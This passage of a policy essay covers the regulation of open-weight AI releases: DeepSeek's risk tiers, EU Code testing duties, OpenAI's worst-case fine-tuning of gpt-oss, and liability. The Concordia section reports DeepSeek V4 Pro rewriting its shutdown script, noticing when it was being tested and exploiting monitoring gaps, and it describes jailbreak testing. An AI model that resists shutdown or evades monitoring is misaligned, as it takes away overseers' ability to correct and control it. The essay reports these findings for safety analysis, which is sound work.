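| Harmful manipulation | 60 | 70 | 60 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 45 | 65 | 30 | L1 |
| Average | 52.5 | 70 | 50.5 | Not used |

On average, the new model is slightly weaker than the best open one. If DeepSeek used averages, it could publish the weights after an ordinary assessment. Under the actual policy, the model's cyberattack score puts the whole release in L3, because a developer cannot publish a model's weights while withholding one of its capabilities.

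The developer might still be able to show a safety margin. The model may be excellent at finding software faults but poor at combining several of them to take over a company's network. An analysis of realistic attacks could then show much less danger than the score indicates. If it doesn't, the developer can offer the model only as a hosted service, subject to a separate assessment, or try to remove some of the skill. A version that scored 65 for cyberattacks would be in L2 and would need the ethics committee's approval. Even a version that scored 45 would need that approval, because the model ties with the best open one in manipulation.

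The tier can also change without the developer doing anything. If a competitor publishes an open model that scores 75 for cyberattacks, the new model, which scores 72, moves from L3 to L1 even though its own capabilities haven't changed.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between the two reference groups determines the range of models that L2 covers. If open models caught up with closed ones, any model that matched the best open one would also match the best closed one and go straight to L3.

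The clearest measurements are in computer security. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results on 70 narrow cyber tasks. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI paired open models with closed ones that had similar average success rates, then counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

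AISI also tested models in simulated computer networks. Across both kinds of test, open-weight models were four to seven months behind frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

A later comparison by CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, does not suggest that open models have since caught up. CAISI rates the cyber abilities of Chinese and American models on an Elo scale, where a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that used to solve 9% of tasks of a certain difficulty would then solve about half. Both countries' models have improved since early 2025, but the Chinese ones have consistently trailed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* finds the new results consistent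 with AISI's estimate. Because CAISI compares countries, its results are only indirect evidence about open and closed models, but the leading Chinese models are mostly open and the leading American ones closed.

Estimates for other abilities vary more. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier used external data to estimate the general gap at four to eight months.

| Measurement | What it covers | Gap in months |
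|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Computer security | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Computer security | 4 to 7 |
| AISI, from outside data | General ability | 4 to 8 |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | Mostly agent and programming tasks | About 1.5 |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index | Many benchmarks combined | About 5 |

None of these figures covers biology on its own, where a small lead might matter most. They also count from the day a closed model becomes available. Companies often have stronger unreleased models, so the real gap between what a closed laboratory can do and what the public can download is probably longer. AISI cautions that its result does not predict how future open models will perform.

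A gap in months is also a poor measure of danger. If closed models improve very quickly, four months can bring more new capability than ten months used to. But the gap still matters to defenders, because it is roughly the time between the first sign of a dangerous ability in a closed model and the day anyone can download a model with a similar ability. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, and adds that the open models are much cheaper to run. NTIA's advice to watch the evidence is therefore harder to follow now than it was in 2024.

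### Small steps that add up

A rule based only on marginal risk has a basic flaw, which is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Write R₀ for the risk before any release and R₁, R₂ and so on for the risk after each one. The risk that n releases add together is

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what is already available. Summing the marginal risks of successive releases cancels the middle terms and leaves the difference in risk between the last release and the starting point. With enough releases, this total can be arbitrarily large even if each marginal risk is small.

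Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack in any year starts at 1%, each release adds 0.2 percentage points, and a regulator rejects only releases that add more than 0.5 points. Every release would pass, and after 20 of them the annual chance would be 5%.

DeepSeek's policy is less exposed to this problem than a purely comparative rule. An L1 model is by definition weaker than something people can already download, so publishing it cannot raise the baseline. Only L2 or L3 models can do that, and they need a red-line analysis. According to 程茜's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), DeepSeek also records how severe and how likely each identified danger is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and how much the release adds, both by itself and cumulatively. It is unclear how a large cumulative figure would affect the decision.

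A regulator could also fix the baseline at a date, say 1 January 2026, and compare every later release with what people could download then. If it allowed one percentage point of added risk in total, the first five releases in the example would pass and the sixth would not.

This stops the slow climb, but the baseline becomes less realistic every year. By 2029 a developer might fail the test with a model far weaker than dozens that anyone can download, and the public would gain nothing from the refusal. An old baseline also ignores improvements in defence. The regulator could move the date forward whenever it found that defenders had caught up, for example because software companies had used models of a certain strength to find and fix the faults that attackers would otherwise exploit. In biology, where vaccines and detection take years to develop, the date would have to stay fixed for much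 longer.

An absolute limit removes the need to choose a date. If the limit in the example were 3%, releases would have to stop after the tenth, however small the steps. But somebody has to estimate the total risk, which is considerably harder than ranking two models on the same test. The limit also treats developers unequally, because those who publish early use up most of the permitted risk and the last to arrive has to hold back a model that is hardly more dangerous than theirs. I still expect an absolute limit to work better for catastrophic harms, where preventing an attack matters more than treating developers equally.

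### When a competitor raises the baseline

Suppose a competitor publishes an untested model that crosses DeepSeek's red line for cyberattacks and becomes the strongest open model. Any slightly weaker model would then fall into L1 and, even if dangerous, would be exempt from red-line analysis, the most important check in DeepSeek's policy.

Defenders of the marginal approach can reply that this is correct. Attackers already have the competitor's model, so withholding a weaker one would barely slow them down, while hospitals and small companies would lose a useful tool. This reply is convincing for determined attackers but less so for everyone else, because a weaker model can still add risk in ways that a capability test misses. It may run on a laptop, while the first model needed a rack of expensive chips. And if hosting sites have removed the first model, many casual users can no longer get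 it, and a second release would give them the same abilities again.

The argument also fails when developers apply it to each other's releases. If two companies plan to publish equally dangerous models in the same week, each can say that its own release makes no difference because the other's model will be available anyway. Each is right if the other goes ahead, but neither model would be available if both held back.

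One fix, which would add fairly little work, is to require a red-line analysis from L1 models too whenever the strongest open model in the domain is near or past a red line. The developer would then have to consider what its release adds, including cheaper hardware and easier access. Another fix is to exclude from the baseline any model whose developer published no safety assessment. Careless developers could then no longer reduce their competitors' duties, but careful developers would sometimes have to analyse models that change very little. That seems acceptable when the rule requires only an extra analysis, but not if it imposed a ban.

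Comparing a release with competitors' models can also help. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent, two other Chinese companies, recently said they would reduce the ability of their advanced models to carry out cyberattacks. If the leading open developers all do this, the baseline rises more slowly, and a developer that follows DeepSeek's approach reaches L2 sooner if it doesn't make the same reductions.

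The comparison can also become outdated after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can bypass its safeguards. It recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a new evaluation. An open provider can use the results of that evaluation mainly to decide about its next model.

### Companies that grade themselves

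DeepSeek chooses the tests, picks the reference models, sets the required safety margin and then approves its own release. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Some of them presumably want the model released on time. 刘 doubts whether companies will strictly keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

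The policy offers some protection against this. The committee can invite outside experts, and ChinaTechNews reports that the teams that evaluate models must be independent of those that manage releases. With each model, DeepSeek promises to publish a summary of the test results, including any by outsiders, and its reasons for the release. It has already paid for an outside assessment of a version of V4-Pro by Concordia AI, which published its findings on 25 November 2026. But DeepSeek does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin, the most important document for an L3 model.

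Once DeepSeek has published the weights, outsiders can test them, and a wrong classification would embarrass the company. This gives DeepSeek a real incentive to be honest, but the tests come too late to prevent the harm from that release.

Developers also face conflicting commercial incentives. They want customers to believe that their models equal the best closed ones, but a developer that advertises this cannot easily tell its ethics committee that its model is ordinary. However, the advertising mostly concerns programming and mathematics. Moonshot AI's launch benchmarks for Kimi K3, for instance, left out biology and computer security, so a developer in its position could advertise the model's general ability and still assign it a low tier in both domains.

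Loose wording also gives a company more discretion. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), another developer's risk policy, limits some of its measures against the theft of unreleased weights to models that are "not inferior to those of at least one open-weight model". Exempting weaker models makes sense, since nobody needs to steal a model that is worse than a free one. Read literally, though, the condition covers almost every new model, because some open models are very weak. The company probably meant the strongest open model, but the same wording in law could lead to years of dispute over its meaning.

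A public body could remove much of this discretion by naming the reference models in each domain and publishing their scores, much as AISI already compares open and closed models on its cyber tasks. This would help small developers most. A team like the start-up in Lisbon cannot test every leading model on biology, but it could run one set of tests on its own model and see whether it came close to the published scores. The body would have to keep the test questions secret or run the tests itself, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer them wrongly.

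## Testing a model before its weights are published

Compute thresholds and comparisons with other models help to decide how much testing a model needs, but somebody still has to do the testing and finish it before any weights are published.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice covers the duties in Article 55 and gives detailed instructions for this testing.

### From framework to model report

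The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a signatory to first write a framework, a standing document on how it will assess and reduce risks. For each main risk, the signatory sets tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its own model has not reached. It describes the precautions needed at each tier and estimates when one of its models will reach the next one. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release.

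A company writing its first safety framework can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a free template from a research group that tests AI models. One tier covers models that succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Before offering such a model to outsiders, the template's hypothetical developer has to check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities. An open provider can't do this for people who get their copy from someone else, so it would need a different precaution or have to withhold the weights. METR does not believe the template reduces risks to an acceptable level.

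The signatory then identifies the risks, always considering these four, as the Code requires: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. DeepSeek's policy covers nearly the same four. The signatory also looks for other serious risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and writes scenarios for how each risk could arise. The Code's list of possible causes includes how a provider releases its model and how easily people can remove the guardrails, so a signatory cannot assess an open release as if it were a hosted service.

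Testers must get as much out of the model as the people likely to misuse it could, for instance by fine-tuning it or giving it more time to reason. They test the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most kinds of test. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one that has already passed or the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified.

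The signatory then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something or people get around the safeguards. If the risk is too high, the signatory can hold the model back, tighten its licence, withdraw it or recall it, and must reduce the risk and repeat the assessment before going ahead. An open provider's only useful choices are to change the model or keep the weights private.

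Finally, the signatory sends the AI Office a model report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. The report also contains the test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It is due by the day of release, but the AI Office can accept it up to 15 working days late if the signatory is acting in good faith and sends a shorter interim report.

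This grace period is badly suited to open weights. The interim report must justify the release but need not include the full results, so the AI Office may first see them three weeks after the public can download the model. An open provider should have to submit the full report before release. This would add little work, because the provider must finish the tests by then anyway.

A few other provisions work differently for open-weight models.

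| Subject | What the Code means for an open provider |
|---|---|
| Safeguards | They must be robust enough for the way the provider distributes the model, including against people who try to fine-tune them away |
| Staged release | The provider can begin with vetted users and keep the weights private at first |
| Theft of the weights | The duty to guard them ends on publication, and never applies to a model weaker than one that the public can already download |
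| Outside evaluators after release | The provider can give them access by publishing the weights, but they also need any version it made with fewer safeguards |

### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's web page on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice listed 21 signatories. They included Mistral AI, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Microsoft, all of which have published the weights of some models. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, Nvidia, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai were not on the list.

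Many of the strongest open models therefore come from companies that have made no commitments under the Code. Article 55 still binds these companies if their models pose systemic risk, as Kimi K3 probably does, but they can show compliance another way. Outsiders can still assess them against the Code. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) applies the Code's requirements for outside testing to eight developers, including Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

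### Which version to test

DeepSeek has promised to test without server-side filters, but this is only a first step, because people also change the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a study in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore asks developers to consider the whole range of versions that other people might make. It treats the results of ordinary tests, in which the tester only types requests and reads answers, as a lower limit on the danger.

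The made-up scores below show how much the choice of version can matter. Each score is the percentage of tasks a version completes in a test of hacking ability. The developer has set a limit of 60 and wants a safety margin of 10 points, so a version passes if it scores 50 or less.

| Version | Who might run it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model with filters | The provider's customers | 10 |
| Published weights without filters | Ordinary downloaders | 25 |
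| Weights that no longer refuse requests | Someone who wants forbidden answers | 42 |
| Weights with further training in hacking, plus tools and ample computing power | A skilled criminal group | 54 |

The developer can offer this model as a hosted service but should not publish the weights. If the developer had only switched off the filters for the test, the score would have been 25 and the developer would have wrongly decided to publish.

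No tester can try every modification, so the result depends on which attacker the testers imitate. The Code makes this choice depend on the scenario, so a developer can assume a weak attacker. A reasonable minimum would be an attacker defined in the Code's security rules, a group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. Governments can do more, but they can often build a capable model themselves, so an open release adds less to their abilities.

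Even after testers decide what kind of attacker to assume, they can underestimate a model. Casper and colleagues note that a small amount of fine-tuning, or letting a model reason repeatedly, can raise its abilities well above what its developer advertises. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that nobody yet knows how to estimate rigorously the worst that a modified model could do. Such tests would also miss some harms. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

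### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI carried out an early test of this kind on gpt-oss. It postponed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing, according to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to have the strongest dangerous capabilities they could produce in biology and computer security. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, while giving it access to a web browser. For computer security, they trained it to write and run code in "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which players break into a practice system to find hidden text. They then compared the retrained versions with other open and closed models.

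The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Compared with other open models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* adds that at least one existing open model came close to the retrained version in most of the biology tests, without special training. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

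Models scored similarly on at least one test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. Such similar scores are a poor basis for deciding which model is safe to publish, but they support the narrower conclusion that gpt-oss added little to what was already available.

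OpenAI asked outsiders to review its method. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) covers how OpenAI tested for the High level in biology and chemistry and in computer security. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. Petropoulos and colleagues complain that OpenAI decided without external oversight, relied on its own internal framework and compared gpt-oss with a moving target. Given METR's review, the complaint about oversight is a little too strong, but OpenAI still made the decision alone. The complaint about a moving target is fair, and applies to any marginal-risk test.

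A worst-case estimate also becomes less reliable with time. Few attackers could have done better than OpenAI in 2025, because it used its own training software, which it calls field-leading. But the weights remain available, and someone who discovers a better training method in 2027 can apply it to them. The safety margin has to allow for several years of progress, which makes it harder to set for an open model than for one the provider can retire.

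Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Petropoulos and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. In August 2026, a year after the release of gpt-oss, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it for hostile fine-tuning before release. Some developers may do such tests privately, but a company that skips them saves money and reaches the market sooner, which is a good argument for making them compulsory.

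DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 provides for testing without filters, which is a clear improvement on testing the hosted product. But unlike OpenAI's test, it does not include retraining the model.

### What happened when DeepSeek's filters were off

A week before DeepSeek posted its policy, a test of one of its models showed how much the filters can matter. DeepSeek commissioned the test from Concordia AI, whose risk framework it drew on for its red lines. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia tested the model with and without additional guardrails and compared it with an earlier version, two other Chinese models (GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

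In one set of tests, the model could edit the script that was meant to shut it down. It rewrote the script to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported a similar finding by a Chinese AI-safety group, which also found that DeepSeek's latest model could exploit gaps in monitoring.

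Concordia found that the model often recognised the shutdown test as a test, which may have changed its behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower than these percentages. Concordia also judged that the model had only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods, so the result is no evidence that it could escape human control. The result does show that a test of the guarded service can miss most of a fault that downloaders will meet. A company that runs the model on its own computers can reduce the danger by placing the shutdown control where the model cannot edit it, but only if somebody tells the company about the fault.

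The filters also made the model much harder to misuse deliberately. Concordia tested it with "jailbreaks", requests worded to get around a model's safety training, and adjusted them in response to its answers. These attacks lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The filters improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, and helped most in biology. However, the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas.

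DeepSeek's tiers would therefore probably put this model in L1, which requires only the ordinary assessment. That assessment is reasonable for misuse risk but less so for a tendency such as resisting shutdown, because a less capable model can be more prone to it. A rule for open releases should set separate limits for what a model can do and for what it does without prompting.

DeepSeek agreed the fee for the assessment in advance and could not revise or veto the findings. This probably satisfies the Code, which requires outside evaluators to be financially independent but does not forbid paying them. Concordia tested the model only through an API, so its results do not cover versions that people have retrained. The results also came too late to affect the release. Concordia published its report 15 weeks after DeepSeek made the model available, which was on 13 August 2026 according to it-daily's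 *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026).

### Whether a law could require lasting safeguards

A legislature could require safeguards that survive modification, rather than relying on tests alone. The best evidence that this is possible comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, removing material related to biological threats from the training data of some. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of it. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

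Filtering removed dangerous knowledge from the models, but they could still use such information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. A person who already has the right documents can therefore get some help from a filtered model. The filtered models were also far smaller than the leading open models, and an attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss did not work.

More recent assessments are cautious. The Singapore Consensus treats selecting training data as a main way to make models resist harmful fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from November 2026, finds that off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against the full range of changes that people can make to a model. Petropoulos and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss such techniques and want developers to invest more in them.

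A law that required safeguards to survive every modification would therefore amount to a ban on open weights for any model with dangerous knowledge, much as a duty to monitor users would. The Code is more flexible. It requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust" for the provider to judge the risk acceptable, given how it releases the model. The provider doesn't have to show that safeguards will last if the model is safe enough without any. But if the model is acceptable only because it refuses certain requests, the provider has to show that the refusals will hold, which it probably cannot do at present.

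A duty to filter training data is more practical, at least in biology. Casper and colleagues give an example of a filter that used less than 1% of the training compute, which suggests that filtering adds little to the direct cost of training. The main drawback is that a model without detailed knowledge of viruses is less useful to scientists, such as a team developing a vaccine. If attackers find it hard to restore that knowledge, so will the team. The team could use a hosted model whose provider checks users' identities, but would lose the privacy and independence that an open model offers.

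A duty to filter training data would be hard to justify in computer security, where it would take knowledge away from defenders too. A legislature could require filtering for a short list of biological topics and rely on the pre-release tests for other fields.

A provider has to filter the training data before anyone can know whether the model would be dangerous without filtering. If it discovers a problem in its final tests, it may have to train the model again. At DeepSeek-V3's rates, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $17 million in chip time. A legislature that wants filtering should therefore ask about it before training starts, when the provider already knows roughly how much compute it will use. The legislature could also ask the provider to test how much effort it takes to restore the removed knowledge. Because the details would be useful to an attacker, the provider should give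 them only to the authorities.

### Who can afford the tests

The Code gives some idea of what serious testing requires. A testing team needs technical skill and knowledge of the danger in question. A relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field is a sign of this. The team also needs engineers, enough computing power to repeat its tests, and time.

The Code suggests 20 working days for most tests. As a rough estimate, if four people spend that long on each of the four compulsory risks, the labour totals 320 working days, or about a year and a half of one person's work. At an assumed $300,000 a year for each specialist, this costs about $440,000, less than 3% of the $17 million for a training run at the EU's threshold. Outside evaluators, computing power and trials with human volunteers would add to the cost. Even if the full cost were three times the labour cost, it would be less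 than a tenth of the cost of the run.

Most companies with a model above the threshold can therefore afford the tests. They may find it harder to hire qualified testers, since few specialists understand both virology and the testing of language models. Casper and colleagues also find little ready-made infrastructure for testing modified models, so each developer has to build much of its own. A university that trained a large model on donated computers might lack both the money and the staff, as could a start-up whose model cost little to train but turned out to be unusually capable.

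The Code lets smaller companies give less detail in their model reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside testing. The AI Office "may provide support or resources" but is not required to. A company that finds no qualified outside evaluator can go ahead without one if it takes the added uncertainty into account. This exception is risky for an open release, because an evaluator found after the weights are published is too late to help prevent the release.

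A more useful allowance covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A provider can skip outside testing if its model scores no higher than the reference on quick, standard benchmarks and has no other feature that makes it more dangerous. The reference model must have passed the full procedure, with a report to the AI Office, or have reached the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. This requirement largely prevents a careless competitor's new model from lowering other providers' duties. A hosted model is probably an unsuitable reference for an open one, since the method of release is a source of risk.

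To use this route, small providers need to know the reference model's architecture, abilities and safeguards, and probably much of what its developer learned in testing. Published weights provide only part of this information. The European Commission's Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. If a large open developer shared its full report with smaller ones in confidence, many of them could avoid repeating an expensive assessment.

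A public body that published reference scores could do the same without waiting for a volunteer, if it also put one of the strongest open models through the full assessment each year, including hostile retraining. A small developer would then pay for a full assessment only if its own model was stronger than the one tested. A government laboratory may also be able to use secret information about weapons in its tests, whereas a private company has to use substitutes.

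Parts of such a system already exist. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents the Shanghai AI Laboratory's assessment of frontier risks in five areas, including cyberattacks and manipulation. In 2026, the AI Office chose 20 organisations, including Concordia AI, for a workshop on the qualifications and independence outside evaluators should have. Petropoulos and colleagues want AI safety institutes to work with specialist agencies, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which already has scientists who study how new technology affects its work.

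Public testing could create queues, and a start-up that waits six months for a free test may lose customers to a company that can pay for its own. The public body would need a deadline, perhaps the same 20 working days, after which the provider could rely on its own results or a private evaluator's. A public laboratory can report its findings without deciding whether a model is released, so whether the authorities should also be able to forbid a release is a separate question.

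Shared testing also has a security advantage. To find out how dangerous a model could become, testers have to make a dangerous version of it, which someone could steal. Every developer that runs a worst-case test must guard or delete that version, even after publishing the ordinary weights. A well-protected public laboratory would probably do this better than a small company, and if it did the work for many companies, there would be fewer dangerous versions to steal.

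## After publication: incidents, modified versions and liability

Pre-release tests miss some faults, and people modify published models in ways that nobody tested. The provider has few ways to respond, because it cannot see or alter most copies. Some duties still make sense for the provider after release, but others suit the people who modify the model or build products on it. If a product injures someone, a court has to decide which of them pays.

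### What a provider can still do

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of an April 2024 workshop, describes 15 safety measures and suggests who should take each one. A provider can still take several of them after release, such as watching public forums for signs of misuse, accepting reports from outsiders and deciding in advance when it will stop hosting a version.

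| Measure | Can an open provider take it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Receive reports of faults and misuse | Yes | People have to know where to send them |
| Report incidents to the authorities | Yes | It knows only what others tell it |
| Warn users | Yes, in public | It usually has no list of users |
| Publish corrected weights | Yes | Users decide whether to switch |
| Stop distributing a version | Yes, on pages it controls | Other copies stay in circulation |
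| Change the licence | Yes, for new downloads | Earlier permissions generally continue |
| Monitor downloaded copies | No | They run on other people's machines |
| Recall or switch off copies | No | The same |

Changing the licence to prohibit continued use, which Partnership on AI suggests as an option for providers, is unlikely to work for an openly licensed model. Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that the permission in a widely used open-source licence persists for everyone who has already downloaded the software.

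In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures, according to the European Commission. The Commission issued a form for these reports in November 2025 (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, 2025). An open provider can only report the incidents it learns of, and it will learn of very few if it makes itself hard to contact. A reporting duty therefore needs to require providers to run a public complaints channel and read the complaints. This would be a small burden, and it would also be useful for less capable models, whose providers have no duty under the AI Act to report incidents.

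Companies that run open models for customers see much more of how the models behave than the original provider does. If these companies had to report serious faults to the original provider, the provider could warn people who run the same model privately.

Ordinary open-source software provides a precedent for correcting faults after publication. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, describes its procedure in *Responsibility follows control*, on dri.es. When someone privately reports a security fault, Drupal's security team keeps it secret while preparing a fix. The team then releases the fix, publishes a warning and tells site owners to upgrade.

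The same procedure would work for a model fault that harms the people who run the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, sometimes rewrote the script meant to shut it down. A company that uses the model wants to know about this and has good reason to install a better version. But someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack will keep the version that gives it, and could learn from a detailed warning which version to look for. A duty to publish corrections can therefore prevent accidents but will do little about deliberate misuse. Where the fault is a dangerous ability, the provider should be able to give the details to the authorities and publish only a general warning.

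Correcting weights is also harder than correcting ordinary software. A programmer can often repair a fault by changing a few lines, whereas a model may need further training, which can alter its behaviour elsewhere. To get the correction, a company that fine-tuned the old version has to repeat its own training on the new weights and test the result. A small team cannot keep correcting every model it has published, so a proportionate duty would let the provider announce at release how long it will support the model.

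### Responsibility according to knowledge and control

Slater argues that legal obligations should reflect an actor's "actual knowledge and control". His main example is a 2025 California law that requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age during account setup and pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but many versions of the free operating system Linux come from volunteers and have no central accounts, so their developers would have had to redesign them. After open-source groups objected, legislators revised the rules to exclude anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Companies that have accounts must still comply.

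Buytaert applies the principle to each group involved with an open model. The developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. A site that hosts the weights controls what it displays about their origin and whether it checks the files. A company that builds a product with the model decides which data and tools the model can use and when a person must approve its actions. Users control whether they deliberately misuse the model. Several groups can be responsible for the same accident, because each had a different opportunity to prevent it.

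He compares this with drink-driving. American states limit how much alcohol a driver may have in the blood, and also require bars to hold licences that they can lose. In many states, a bar that chooses to serve a visibly drunk customer can be liable for an accident he causes later, even though it has no control over the car.

The obvious objection to basing duties only on control is that an open provider lacks control because it gave it away. A company that hosts its model has to watch for misuse, while a competitor that publishes the same model avoids the work and the expense. Companies would then have an incentive to make their models harder to control in order to reduce their duties.

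Buytaert's own argument contains part of the answer. He accepts that release could be the last point at which anyone has meaningful control over a very dangerous model. The provider has complete control over that release. It should therefore be responsible for releasing the model carelessly, even though the harm comes later and through someone else, but it cannot reasonably be responsible for failing to switch off a stranger's copy.

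Some disagreement remains about who is responsible for foreseeable misuse. Any provider of a popular open model knows that somebody will remove its safeguards. The person who removes them could be solely responsible, or the provider could share responsibility because it knew this would happen. The bar analogy supports shared responsibility, at least when the provider ignored a specific and serious danger. It is much less persuasive when the model adds little to what criminals can already get, just as nobody blames a bar for the actions of a customer who drank no alcohol there.

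Slater's phrase "actual knowledge" also needs care, because a provider that skips its tests has no actual knowledge of what they would have found. A law should therefore judge providers by what a competent provider would have known at the time of release, so that it doesn't reward them for skipping tests.

### Open-source stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU already sets lighter duties for those who support software without selling it. Its Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of software and connected devices, largely excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. As Slater notes, it also creates a tailored regime for "open-source software stewards". These are organisations, typically foundations, that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use but are not its manufacturers.

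| | Manufacturer | Steward |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Assess the product's security risks and show that it meets the Act's requirements | Have a written policy that encourages secure development |
| When someone finds a fault | Fix it throughout the support period | Have a policy for handling faults and sharing information about them |
| When attackers exploit a fault | Report it | Report it, as far as the steward is involved in development |
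| Dealing with the authorities | Cooperate, and correct or withdraw the product if necessary | Cooperate |
| Fines under the Act | Yes | No |

A steward can perform all its duties without knowing who uses the software. Manufacturers that put the software into their products have heavier duties and must check the components they use. This arrangement suits a foundation that maintains a modest open model for hospitals or schools, because each supplier can test the product it sells.

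The scheme would work poorly for a frontier-scale model. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI train models themselves and run commercial services with them, so they look much more like manufacturers than stewards. The scheme also assumes that a manufacturer stands between the free software and the public, but no manufacturer can catch the problem when a criminal downloads a model and uses it at home. A duty without a fine may not persuade a large company to delay a profitable release.

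### How SB 1047 treated other people's copies

In 2024, California's legislators tried to impose duties on developers of the largest models, including open ones. Their *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to EA Crux Project's *California SB 1047*.

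The bill required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown" of their models. *SB 1047*, by accountableai, points out that the original wording of this duty was incompatible with open release, because a developer cannot switch off a copy that someone else has taken. The legislature then limited the duty to training and to copies "controlled by a developer". The amended bill made a similar distinction throughout its other duties.

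| Duty in the amended bill | Did it extend to copies outside the developer's control? |
|---|---|
| Be able to shut the model down | No |
| Report safety incidents affecting altered or unaltered copies within 72 hours | No |
| Test whether altered versions could cause critical harm | Yes |
| Take reasonable care to build in appropriate safeguards | Yes |
| Take reasonable care to make harm traceable to the model, as far as reasonably possible | Yes |
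| Withhold the model if it or its altered versions pose an unreasonable risk | Yes |

Before release, the developer had to fulfil the duties that extended to everyone's copies. After release, its duties covered only the copies it could still control. This division seems right because it holds the developer responsible for its decision to publish without later requiring it to do the impossible.

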